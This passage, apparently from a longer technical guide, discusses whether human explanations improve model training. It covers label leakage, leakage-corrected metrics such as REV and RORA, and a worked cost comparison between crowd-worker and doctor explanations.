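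Shuffling explanations only at test time doesn't show whether they added anything to the labels. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) paired explanations with claims chosen at random from eight, and accuracy fell to about one in eight. No model could do better than that at predicting a random choice, so the result would have been the same for a model that didn't use the explanations. It therefore isn't evidence that the paper's model uses them, as the paper claims.

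### Explanations that give the answer away

Label leakage occurs when an explanation reveals the label without giving a reason for it. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human explanation is "Chuck Norris is a person. Horses are bigger than people. People can ride horses." The paper compares explanations like this with a sentence that only states the correct answer, such as "The answer is True". When a model could read the explanation before answering, the human explanations raised its accuracy by 14 percentage points, and the sentence stating the answer raised it by 41.

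Leakage complicates the results of Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, who scored datasets by how much their explanations improve predictions. Their score adds two differences in accuracy:

score = (A_both − A_none) + (A_test − A_none)

The table shows results for T5, another small model from that period. A_none is accuracy without explanations, A_test is accuracy when the model sees them only at test time, and A_both is accuracy when it sees them in training and at test time. The first three columns of figures are percentages.

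| Dataset | No explanations | At test time only | In training and at test time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 57.2 | 74.6 | 98.9 | 0.591 |
| CoS-E, five options | 60.8 | 61.0 | 80.3 | 0.197 |
| e-SNLI | 90.7 | 67.6 | 98.1 | −0.157 |

ECQA has the same kind of everyday questions as CoS-E, but its explanations are longer and more careful. Human raters had judged the CoS-E explanations poor, so Yao and colleagues conclude that explanations can help a model even when people rate them low. But the model was given the explanations at test time, and many CoS-E explanations contain the correct answer. The model may have learned to find the answer in the explanation.

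The researchers also trained models with explanations and tested them without any. On ECQA and the three-option version of CoS-E, these models did worse than models trained on labels alone, apparently because they had come to rely on the explanations. This is the relevant result for a developer whose users won't supply explanations.

One way to correct for leakage is to compare an explanation with an empty one. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, turn the question and its answer into a statement, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." If b is this restatement, r the explanation and y the label, then

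REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

where g is the probability that a model gives the label after reading both texts, and g′ the probability from a model that reads only the restatement. A positive score means that the explanation adds something.

This measure failed in Jiang and colleagues' test, where the human explanations scored −0.038 and the sentence "The answer is True" scored 0.147. They point out that a restatement can reveal the answer almost completely, which leaves almost nothing for a good explanation to add.

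The paper's own measure first uses a small model, too simple to follow the reasoning, to identify the words that give the label away. Another model rewrites those words to suggest different labels. A final model then trains on all the versions, so that it learns to ignore words that no longer predict the label. The measure scored the human explanations at 0.115, the empty sentence that only states the answer at 0.038, and the two combined at 0.119, so adding the answer to the explanations barely changed the score.

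Hiding explanations at test time is simpler and prevents this kind of cheating. Pruthi and colleagues checked this with highlights that encoded the label, marking the first tenth of a review if it was positive and the second tenth if it was negative. A student given these highlights at test time could have scored 100 per cent. When the highlights were hidden at test time, training on them lowered the student's accuracy from 91.5 to 82.8 per cent with 1,000 training reviews.

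Training one of the models on restatements is still worthwhile. If a model trained to write "Mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" improves as much as one trained on the annotators' sentences, the benefit probably came from repeating the answer.

### Explanations written by a model

The last comparison is with explanations written by a language model that receives the same items and labels as the annotators. GPT-4's explanations scored 0.283 on Jiang and colleagues' measure, more than twice the score of the human ones. But the human explanations in that dataset were lists of facts that left out the reasoning, so the comparison favored GPT-4. Human and model-written explanations performed comparably when researchers used them as examples in a prompt.

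*RationalRewards* (2026) shows how easily a developer can add reasons to existing labels. It started with about 80,000 human preferences between images, none with an explanation, and had a 32-billion-parameter model explain each choice. About 72 per cent of the explanations passed a check that they predicted the recorded preference. A check like this doesn't rule out leakage, because an explanation that merely names the preferred image could pass it.

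If model-written explanations work as well as human ones, the human ones may still have been informative, but the developer didn't need to pay for them. Human explanations are most likely to add something on items where the model would have chosen a different label. A developer can find these items by asking the model for its label before showing it the annotator's, and then compare the two kinds of explanation on those items alone.

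### A worked budget

Suppose a developer has £3,000 to spend on one of two projects. Crowd workers who earn £15 an hour can label a short comment in one minute, or label and explain it in three. Doctors who earn £150 an hour need ten minutes to read and judge a medical conversation, but only two more to write their reason, because they have already worked it out. These figures are invented, and a developer would replace the times with ones from a pilot.

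| | Crowd workers | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of work | 12,000 | 1,200 |
| Labels alone | 12,000 | 120 |
| Labels with explanations | 4,000 | 100 |
| Plain labels that each explained item must replace | 3 | 1.2 |

To break even, a crowd worker's explanation has to be worth two extra labels, and a doctor's only a fifth of one.

The developer can convert this into accuracy. If doubling the number of labels adds g percentage points, and each explained item costs as much as k plain ones, the explanations must add at least

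required gain = g × log₂(k)

With g at 2 points, the crowd workers' explanations must raise accuracy by 3.2 points over the same items without explanations, and the doctors' explanations by only 0.5 points. Accuracy may rise faster when there are so few labels, but even if g were 6 points for the doctors, their explanations would need to raise accuracy by only 1.6 points.

The doctors' explanations are a better purchase because most of the time goes into reaching the verdict, so explaining it adds little to the price. Their higher pay doesn't affect the comparison, since it raises the price of labels and explanations equally. If a doctor needed another 20 minutes to look up references for her reason, each explained item would have to replace three labels, just as for the crowd workers.

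Explaining only some items lowers the required gain. If the crowd workers explain a quarter of the comments, the money buys 8,000 labels, 2,000 of them with explanations, and the explanations must add 1.2 points instead of 3.2. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* suggests partial explanation can work. On a task unlike those in training, the reward model's accuracy was 54 per cent without reasons, 78 per cent with reasons for a quarter of the comparisons, and 82 per cent with reasons for all of them.

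Human-written explanations are harder to justify when a model can write explanations too. Instead of buying 100 labels with explanations from doctors, the developer could buy 120 labels alone and have a model explain them for almost nothing. The 100 labels explained by doctors would then be likely to do better only if the doctors' reasons include something the model doesn't know.

A pilot can supply the numbers for this calculation. Training on half the labels and then on all of them gives an estimate of g, and training on the same items with and without explanations shows how much the explanations add. If a model is right 80 per cent of the time on 1,000 test items, the margin of error is about plus or minus 2.5 points. A test of that size could detect a large benefit from the crowd workers' explanations, but not the half-point gain that would justify the doctors' explanations. Detecting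 a gain that small would take many thousands more test labels, which doctors would also have to supply.
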